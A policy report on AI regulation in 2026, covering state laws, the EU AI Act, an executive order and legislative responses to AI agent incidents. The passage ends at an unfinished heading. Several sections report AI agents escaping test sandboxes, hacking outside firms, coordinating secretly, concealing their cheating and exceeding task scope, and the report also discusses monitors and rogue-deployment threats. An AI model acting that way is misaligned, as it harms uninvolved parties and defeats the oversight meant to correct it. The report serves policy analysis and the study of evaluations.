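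The ban on releasing unsafe models disappeared, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and secured a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department can write rules under the act, a power that the agency in charge of California's law lacks. Large developers must file a statement with it before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state, and they pay the office's running costs. The office cannot refuse permission, but a regulator with its own income and rule-making powers may be able to ask for more later without a new law.

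Without a disaster to prompt them, the legislatures of California and New York both voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but each state's governor stopped the ban. Advance evidence can therefore persuade legislators to do more than require disclosure. Some may have found it easier to vote for a strict bill because they expected the governor to soften it, but the large majorities in California suggest that the ban itself had real support.

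Illinois went further than either state. Capitol News Illinois reported that SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 in late May 2026, and only five senators opposed it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, before the agent break-ins that became public later that month, so the law can't have been a response to them.

Illinois had suffered no catastrophe when legislators considered the bill, and much of the case for it rested on evidence of possible harm. In testimony reported in CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Scott Wisor of Secure AI told legislators that three leading companies had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. But the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said the harms were no longer theoretical. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty,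 2026) reports that he cited a mass shooting supposedly inspired by AI and the use of AI to attack a municipal water utility.

From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in the California or New York laws. The requirement partly restores a provision that California dropped, but the auditor's task is narrow. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audit confirms that a company complies with its own standards. Wisor acknowledged that a company could follow a poor safety plan, pass the audit and still release something risky. TechNet worried that auditors would have too much discretion because there were no national standards for them to apply.

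OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. OpenAI told a Senate committee that it preferred federal rules but thought aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction. This gave each state an incentive to copy the previous state's law and add a little. A developer that has already written a safety plan for California can reuse it in Illinois, so its main extra cost is the audit. Lawmakers estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market.

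Illinois is good evidence that requirements can become stricter in steps without a major failure. Whether those requirements will last is less certain. Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and DWT expects the California and New York laws to be prime targets.

### ChatGPT and the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal classified AI systems by their intended use. It prohibited a few uses, set demanding rules for high-risk ones such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and left most others alone. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says the proposal mainly aimed to give the single market one set of rules for AI. The proposal had no provisions for foundation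 models, which are trained on broad data and can serve as the basis for many products.

ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months, and its popularity surprised EU legislators. It was a capability demonstration that revealed a gap in the draft law more than a particular danger. The draft sorted systems by use, and a system that can write essays, computer code and court filings has no single use, so it did not clearly fit any category.

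The EU was discussing rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) traces the discussion to the Council, where national governments negotiate. In 2022, under the French presidency, the Council's draft applied some duties to general-purpose AI that might be put to high-risk uses, and the Czech presidency proposed going further. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament proposed duties for foundation models whatever their use. Its June 2023 text met strong resistance. Germany, France and Italy wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct instead, according to Kroet's *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act* (2024). Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks, and Parliament approved the act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024.

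The compromise kept binding duties. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate the risks, act to reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. These duties began to apply in August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later. They are stronger than anything in SB 53, which requires developers to follow a safety plan but lets them decide most of its content.

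The EU probably got this far without a disaster mainly because a bill on AI was already in progress. In 2023, advocates only had to persuade the EU to widen what that bill covered. The safety review in the 1938 drug law had also been added to a bill already in progress. A new, separate proposal on foundation models might well have failed, since three of the largest member states were against it.

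The EU later postponed other parts of the act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices start in August 2028. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software that only assists users no longer counts automatically. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they must support that understanding.

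The official explanation for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, confirms that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard only that October. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, points to the talk of competitiveness around the amendment. Raposo believes the act overregulates, and complains that the EU had only given itself more time. The two explanations are compatible, since governments that wanted a delay could justify it by citing the late standards.

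The same amendment banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Bommasani and colleagues had listed such images among the harms with clear and established evidence. The EU therefore postponed precautions against expected harm while banning a harm that was already happening. Precautions may be easier to postpone because no victims are demanding them. But the high-risk rules were also far more expensive to follow than the bans, and the EU did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which are also precautions.

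### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms. OpenAI soon had a similar model. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, traces Trump's executive order on AI and cybersecurity to these events.

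These software flaws were better evidence than legislators had in California or Brussels. Engineers could confirm the flaws by reproducing them, and banks and the government were using the affected systems at the time. For a few weeks, a similarly strong response seemed likely. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines.

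The idea met opposition from the industry and from other parts of the White House. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 with technology executives present, but the administration called off the signing at the last minute. According to CSIS, the president and senior advisers had concerns, and technology executives objected. The draft was already voluntary and gave the government access to new models for 90 days. The version Trump signed on June 2 allowed 30 days at most.

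Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may choose to let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, but the White House did not authorise mandatory licensing. The compulsory parts of the order apply to federal agencies, several of which had 30 days to start strengthening their own defences to prepare for models like Mythos.

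CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if a big developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow or the review was too short. On August 3 an official confirmed that the administration had finalised the details, but CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) could not report what they were. The tests were also classified, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the arrangement would work.

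At least one federal action was compulsory. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. The government could therefore compel a developer to act based on evidence about one model, even while its general policy relied on cooperation. This may also make the cooperation less voluntary than it looks, since a developer that saw this happen to a competitor has a good reason to show the government its next model early.

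A new president can quickly cancel a predecessor's order. Joe Biden's October 2023 order had given agencies some of the same tasks, and Trump rescinded it on the first day of his new term. A statute would be harder to undo. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which appeared in draft in June 2026, would set transparency and assessment rules for frontier models and provide for security testing. On July 9, the Congressional Research Service still described it as a discussion draft, a text legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Mythos had led to an executive order in less than two months, but Congress was much further from acting.

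A second warning of this kind came on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but both sped up their own move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. The government therefore had the evidence before any known harm, and a replacement already existed, as it had for spray cans. These conditions favor early action, but the obvious action is to replace the encryption, which would not regulate the models that found the weaknesses.

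### When evidence led to binding duties

In the United States, evidence available before any major failure has mostly led to disclosure laws in the states and voluntary access at the federal level. Under the disclosure laws, a company can be fined for publishing nothing or for making false statements, but developers still decide whether to release a model. Of the general rules, only the EU's go much further, by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find.

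The strength of the evidence does not explain this difference. ChatGPT revealed little about catastrophic risk but contributed to the strictest of these laws, while the far more alarming Mythos led to one of the weakest. The EU had a bill in progress and no single official who could veto it. California and New York also had bills, but their governors insisted on milder ones. In Washington, no bill was close to passing, and the president had promised to remove burdens on AI companies. With so few cases, other explanations are possible. For instance, the EU has fewer frontier developers to offend, although France, home of the AI company Mistral, resisted binding duties for much of the negotiation.

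A disaster might have overcome the objections of Governors Newsom and Hochul, but other things could have too, because they objected to particular provisions and not to regulation itself. Illinois, for example, brought back the annual audit once the largest developers had accepted it. Adding provisions this way is slow, and so far it has not restored the ban on releasing dangerous models.

Nearly all of the evidence also came from the companies the rules would govern. The California report relied on their safety documents, Wisor's testimony cited their evaluations, and the public learned about Mythos because Anthropic chose to announce it. If such announcements regularly led to strict rules, companies might test less or keep the results private. Disclosure laws partly remove that choice, so they may matter more for the evidence they force companies to disclose than for anything they directly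 prevent.

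## What did the agent incidents of 2026 change?

Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. Five days later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had instructed the agents to do this. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests. Legislators had been debating predictions, and these incidents gave them actual events to discuss.

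### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It put them in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access, and left out some of the safeguards in its public products so that it could see the models' full abilities. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the test had 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They got out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and attacked its systems from July 11 to July 13. Most of them already had an answer that would have passed, but they carried on because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it.

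Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the Senate hearing on September 30 that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. He said that roughly 1,200 of them had joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents spent days trying to hide their cheating. A few refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

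Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its role on July 21. It later admitted that one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. OpenAI was not running its software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour on these tests. The company calculated that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

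The incident did little harm, as the agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and OpenAI's own customers were unaffected. But *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) describes it as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems on their own from start to finish. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude for espionage, but people directed the campaign. Claude Mythos had also escaped a test environment, but a simulated user had told it to, and it did not then attack anyone.

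METR had warned of something close to what happened in July. In the spring, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, write that people had often dismissed such predictions as hypothetical or alarmist, and that some security experts had expected nothing to change until there was a "Three Mile Island for AI".

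### Medicare and the other incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but finds no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treats the disclosures as evidence of an industry-wide weakness.

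In June, an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". So although the attack on Hugging Face was the first such case to become public, it may not have been the first to happen. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

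None of these incidents was a disaster, but they happened in quick succession, as events that open policy windows often do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face attack might not lead to regulation by itself but could have more effect because it came so soon after Mythos.

### Bills, inquiries and a lawsuit

The table lists the main official and legal responses up to early December 2026. None of them is a new law.

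| Date | Response | What it would require | Earlier form? | Status in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers must be able to shut down their models, and the government could order them to | Yes, a text dated July 13 | In committee |
| August 4 (reported) | Inquiry by 15 Republican state attorneys general | No new rule | No | No enforcement reported |
| September 3 | Gottheimer-Lawler bill | Federal security standards for using agents, voluntary for most organisations | None reported | Not passed |
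| September 29 | Lawsuit against OpenAI | A court order to keep its agents out of other people's systems | No, but it relies on an existing state law | No ruling reported |
| September 30 | Senate subcommittee hearing | No new rule | No | Held |
| October 1 | Hawley-Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | In part, an earlier liability bill | Not passed |
| November | Australian government's plans | Tighter regulation of AI | In part, proposals from 2024 | No law |

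Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models whose training used more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a model slowed, suspended or shut down, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

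Rep. Ted Lieu's office said in a press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the bill addressed the problems caused by two recent incidents, the Hugging Face attack and the June episode in which the Commerce Department used export rules against two Anthropic models. But the published text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. It also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its definition of an incident. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* that a break-in identical to the Hugging Face attack would therefore not appear to trigger the emergency power.

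The drafters may have wanted to let companies test dangerous models without fear of penalties, which was reasonable before anyone knew that a test could harm an outsider. As Kingdon's account would lead us to expect, the sponsors already had a proposal when the issue drew attention, so they presented it as the answer to a problem it did not quite fit. Congress could still amend the proposal, as it amended the 1938 drug bill after Elixir Sulfanilamide.

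The bill from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, is milder. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the bill would give a federal standards agency a year to write guidance on monitoring and testing agents and keeping tamper-proof logs of what they do. Companies bidding for federal contracts would face pressure to follow the guidance. The cybersecurity firm Palo Alto Networks and several trade groups support the bill, which isn't surprising, because it requires little of most companies and might create demand for security products. It also mainly addresses organisations that use agents, whereas the July failure happened inside a company that trains them.

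Hawley and Murphy's bill fits the incident better. Hawley told Roll Call that it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A court would then decide whether OpenAI was reckless. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, has sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law, seeking an injunction instead of damages. The lawsuit may show how far existing law already goes. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

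Before the break-in, in September 2025, Hawley had already co-sponsored one bill on product liability for AI and, with Blumenthal, another on federal testing. A year later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on the testing bill. The Australian government had also proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024 and then decided against a separate law, so the Medicare breach may have revived an idea that ministers had dropped.

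### Why the Senate talks failed

The most serious attempt at a quick federal law involved talks among Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. People who knew about the talks considered them the only realistic chance of passing an AI safety bill before the November elections. According to their account in LaCasse (2026), *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction, rather than the Hugging Face attack. If so, the Senate came closest to acting in response to an insider's warning, not an incident that caused harm.

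The talks did not last. On September 16, Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the window for action before the elections was "essentially shut". Less than two weeks later, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the senators might not even manage to introduce a bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president who still opposed regulation.

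Much of the disagreement was about competition with China. At the September 30 hearing, Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried about falling behind China. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that controls the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. The break-in showed that agents could escape an American company's control, but it could not settle this argument because it provided no evidence of what China would do.

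More ambitious bills followed the elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under discussion by December 4. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
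- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Its rules on internal use and harm to third parties address the Hugging Face incident far more directly than the Kill Switch Act does. Its sponsors had over four months to study the incident, while Lieu and Moran had two days.

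### What did take effect

After the incident, California enacted two relevant laws, both of which Newsom had signed by September 10. SB 813 creates the voluntary assessment scheme. AB 1405 requires auditors of AI systems to register with the state and sets a January 2029 deadline for creating the register. Neither law concerns escapes from testing, and LaCasse notes that neither requires a kill switch. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, before the break-ins, though the break-ins may have made them easier to sign.

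The White House moved faster than Congress. On September 29 President Trump met AI executives, who signed a commitment to safety measures including "layers of controls and audits". Trump called it "morally binding", which means that nobody can sue over it. Nextgov's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) covered the commitment and a new executive order. By December a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. If they comply, outside audits will begin a year before Illinois requires them. Hashim and colleagues think the administration already operates something close to approval before release, so a licensing law would partly formalize what officials already do.

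It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the agent incidents. The administration had begun to intervene after Mythos, before any agent had broken into Hugging Face. But the June order concerned what hackers could do with models, while a requirement to hire safety auditors has more to do with how a company controls its own models. The summer's incidents explain that change in focus better than Mythos does.

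### What companies changed without a law

OpenAI made the largest changes. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had tightened controls even though this slowed its research. Within a week it had also shut down the research prototype involved. On August 18 it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule that staff must stop a training run or test if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about a model is false.

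The company was also rewriting its main safety document. Most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic said its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, although it had begun disclosing break-ins by its own models less than three weeks earlier.

These changes did not prevent another escape. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It also held back its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the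 risk of unauthorised behaviour.

On the day it announced the delay, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally, these would be safety cases like those in the House's bill on driverless trucks. OpenAI called that an aspiration, since nobody yet knows how to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. By November 18, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced them in some form. It had also cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

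A law would probably have taken longer to produce any of this. OpenAI also accepted a delay to its largest planned training run, which was still on hold in late August, and extra computing for safety monitoring, which eWeek puts at 20% during development. But the company decides how long the measures last. If it includes them in the safety plan that California's SB 53 requires it to publish, the state could fine it for not following them, although OpenAI could still revise the plan.

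Frontier developers also signed a joint letter on "pacing" AI development. Their motive is much the same as that of the power companies that began inspecting one another's plants after Three Mile Island, but signing a letter involves no inspection.

OpenAI's position on regulation also changed. In July, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face asked for new rules. On September 9, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. This may not reflect a change in its views, since companies often prefer one federal law to several state laws, and OpenAI had expressed that preference when discussing the Illinois bill. The lobbying still matters politically because industry opposition had helped weaken earlier proposals.

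### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), AI was a newly prominent issue, and candidates of both parties campaigned on it. Their main themes were job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, rather than agents that break out of tests.

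AI probably decided few votes. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) finds little sign that it did outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. Democrats won widely that year, so these results may partly reflect which candidates each side backed. Legislators may still draw a lesson from them, and their fear of the industry's money matters more for a future bill than how many voters had AI in mind.

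The public supports AI rules in general. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. The question was too broad to show much about which guardrails people would accept, or whether they would vote against politicians who failed to provide them.

The change of control more directly affects what reaches a vote. As with gun laws after mass shootings, the party in power may decide what kind of law follows. Before the elections, House Democrats were planning a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects tougher oversight and possibly a federal standard, but not an end to differing state laws. Strong legislation has also become much more likely, according to Transformer. A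 bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

### A warning shot or a careless company

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the senators in September, "These are our warning shots," and added that "next time, we may not be so lucky." On this view, the small amount of harm matters less than the fact that the agents got around technical controls, cooperated without being told to and concealed their behaviour, all of which more capable models will do better. Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout development and closer monitoring. OpenAI had itself called the incident a warning shot in August.

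In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, a Lawfare article, law professor Klonick (2026) objects that this account suits OpenAI too well. The company had switched off its safeguards, set up its test environment badly and exposed an outsider to harm, then described the result as proof of how capable its models were. Klonick worries that legislators who accept this description will choose the wrong remedy, but does not accuse OpenAI of staging the break-in for publicity. They might require a kill switch, which is meant for a machine that is too powerful, when Klonick thinks the evidence points to an ordinary firm that cut corners. Rules are also hard to replace once they exist, as happened with website consent notices. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits, liability for harm to outsiders and security standards for internal testing.

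OpenAI's technical findings, published four weeks after Klonick wrote on July 29, support parts of both accounts. The missed signals in May and the absence of monitoring look like carelessness. OpenAI also found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when given the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. However, Klonick's conclusion that the models escaped "because someone left the door open" now looks too simple, because the agents found previously unknown software flaws and hundreds of agents worked together. Anthropic's incidents, which began with a configuration error, fit Klonick's description better.

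The two accounts differ less on policy than on what to blame for the incidents. Hobbhahn and Klonick both want outsiders to check what happens inside AI companies before a model is released, which counts against the Kill Switch Act's exemption for testing. They differ on how much good security would achieve. If carelessness was the main cause, a well-run company could carry on building more capable models. If the models' capability was the main cause, even careful companies may eventually need to slow down, which is far more expensive and would meet much more resistance.

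### Many bills and few laws, so far

So far, the political response fits the pattern of earlier failures. Members of Congress wrote at least seven bills or drafts on AI safety or liability between OpenAI's disclosure and early December, but Congress had passed none of them by then. The later proposals were more ambitious, and most of their named sponsors are Democrats. This may make them hard for moderates to accept, as with the environmental bills in Matthew Kahn's study.

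But four and a half months is too short to judge. None of the laws that followed the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings, the *Exxon Valdez* spill and the 737 MAX crashes passed that quickly.

Congress would probably pass few AI laws even if the incidents had made no difference, because most bills fail. Nobody has yet compared the number of AI bills before and after July, the way Luca and colleagues did for gun bills. Legislators were already writing many AI bills, and Mythos, Coxon's resignation and the elections all happened within a few months of the break-ins. The responses that name the Hugging Face attack, such as Hawley's investigation and the lawsuit, are the safest to attribute to it.

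The attack also lacked some of the features that helped earlier failures prompt regulation. There was nothing to film, and the main victim, Hugging Face, was not angry. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had done everything on their own. After an oil spill, fishermen and local residents demand action, but here the demands came from campaign groups such as ControlAI. Their demands were less surprising because they had wanted strict rules before the break-in.

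Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its provisions would not apply for another 18 months, which could limit its effect. If Congress passed it in early 2027, developers would not have to follow most of it until the second half of 2028, about two years after the break-in.

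## What can tests before deployment show about an AI agent?

The three AI bills under discussion in Congress in early December 2026 would all require evaluations of advanced models. Evaluations can show a lot about what an agent can do, but much less about how it will behave once thousands of organisations are using it.

### How an agent evaluation works

An evaluator turns a concern, such as whether an agent could break into a company's network, into a task with a result that someone can check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses simulated networks called "cyber ranges", in which an agent might have to retrieve a protected piece of data called a flag. In July 2026, AISI ran one such challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new range with an existing one. The test went wrong, so AISI's *Incident Report* describes the arrangements in unusual detail.

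The evaluator also decides which tools and safeguards the agent will have. AISI gave its agents access to the internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. This is sensible for measuring the most a model can do, but it makes the results a poor guide to the product the public uses. OpenAI's models, for example, were far less likely to attack infrastructure under the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT.

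Evaluators then give the agent a budget that limits its time, its spending or the amount of text it can produce. They normally run each task several times, because a model generates text partly at random and two attempts can go very differently.

It is easy to score whether an agent found the flag, but harder to score its conduct. An agent can get the right answer by unacceptable means, so someone has to review the transcript of what it did. AISI used automated scans of the transcripts and also had experts read them.

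The last step, estimating risk from a score, depends most on judgement. An agent that succeeds on a cyber range can carry out the tested attack under the test conditions. The danger to a hospital also depends on its defences and on how many people would use an agent to attack it, which the score doesn't measure.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 300 times and sees no failures. If the agent fails in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1%. When no run fails, dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

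Customers may use an agent far more often than evaluators test it. If the failure rate could be as high as 1%, then 100,000 similar runs could produce anywhere from no failures to about 1,000, and evaluators cannot tell from the test where in that range the number would fall. To show that the agent fails less than once in 100,000 runs, they would need about 300,000 runs without a failure, which takes a lot of computing if each run lasts hours.

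AISI's test was much smaller. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between about 11% and 35%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that takes such actions in up to 28% of runs could plausibly take none in nine, so each model's results are only weak evidence that it was safer than Mythos 5.

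The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. The calculation for 300 runs is invalid if one run can affect the next, and it applies only to the tasks tested. An evaluator could have watched a coding agent work safely with one hosting company's databases 300 times without learning that Railway, the host in the PocketOS case, had no way to undo a deletion.

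A failure rate also doesn't measure how severe the failures are. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, but most came from one agent that kept going for a long time, and its behaviour was far more worrying than the rest.

Finally, a report of no failures means only that nobody noticed any. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had reached real systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It deserves credit for looking again, but its first count was wrong even though it already had all the records.

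### The public testers

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test AI in 2023. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions that now have such a body. Some of these bodies test agents. South Korea and Singapore, for instance, recently ran joint tests of whether agents leak data.

AISI tests leading models before their release and publishes some of its findings, including a report on trends across models. It published its account of the July incident within about a week and, in October, a separate analysis of the agents' behaviour. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. AISI can switch off developers' filters because they trust it as a testing partner, so it has to protect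 that relationship while reporting on their products.

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), discloses less. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased advanced models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That announcement, from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, included no results. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and the hacking tests under the June executive order are also classified.

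CAISI has published more about foreign models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure model it tested from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. This finding is useful to legislators, but to decide on rules for American developers they need evidence about those developers' unreleased models, and most of that evidence is secret.

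Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a detailed account of how a model attacked a network could help someone repeat the attack. But to check a test, outsiders need to know at least how many runs there were, which tools the agent had and how large its budget was.

### Why results go out of date

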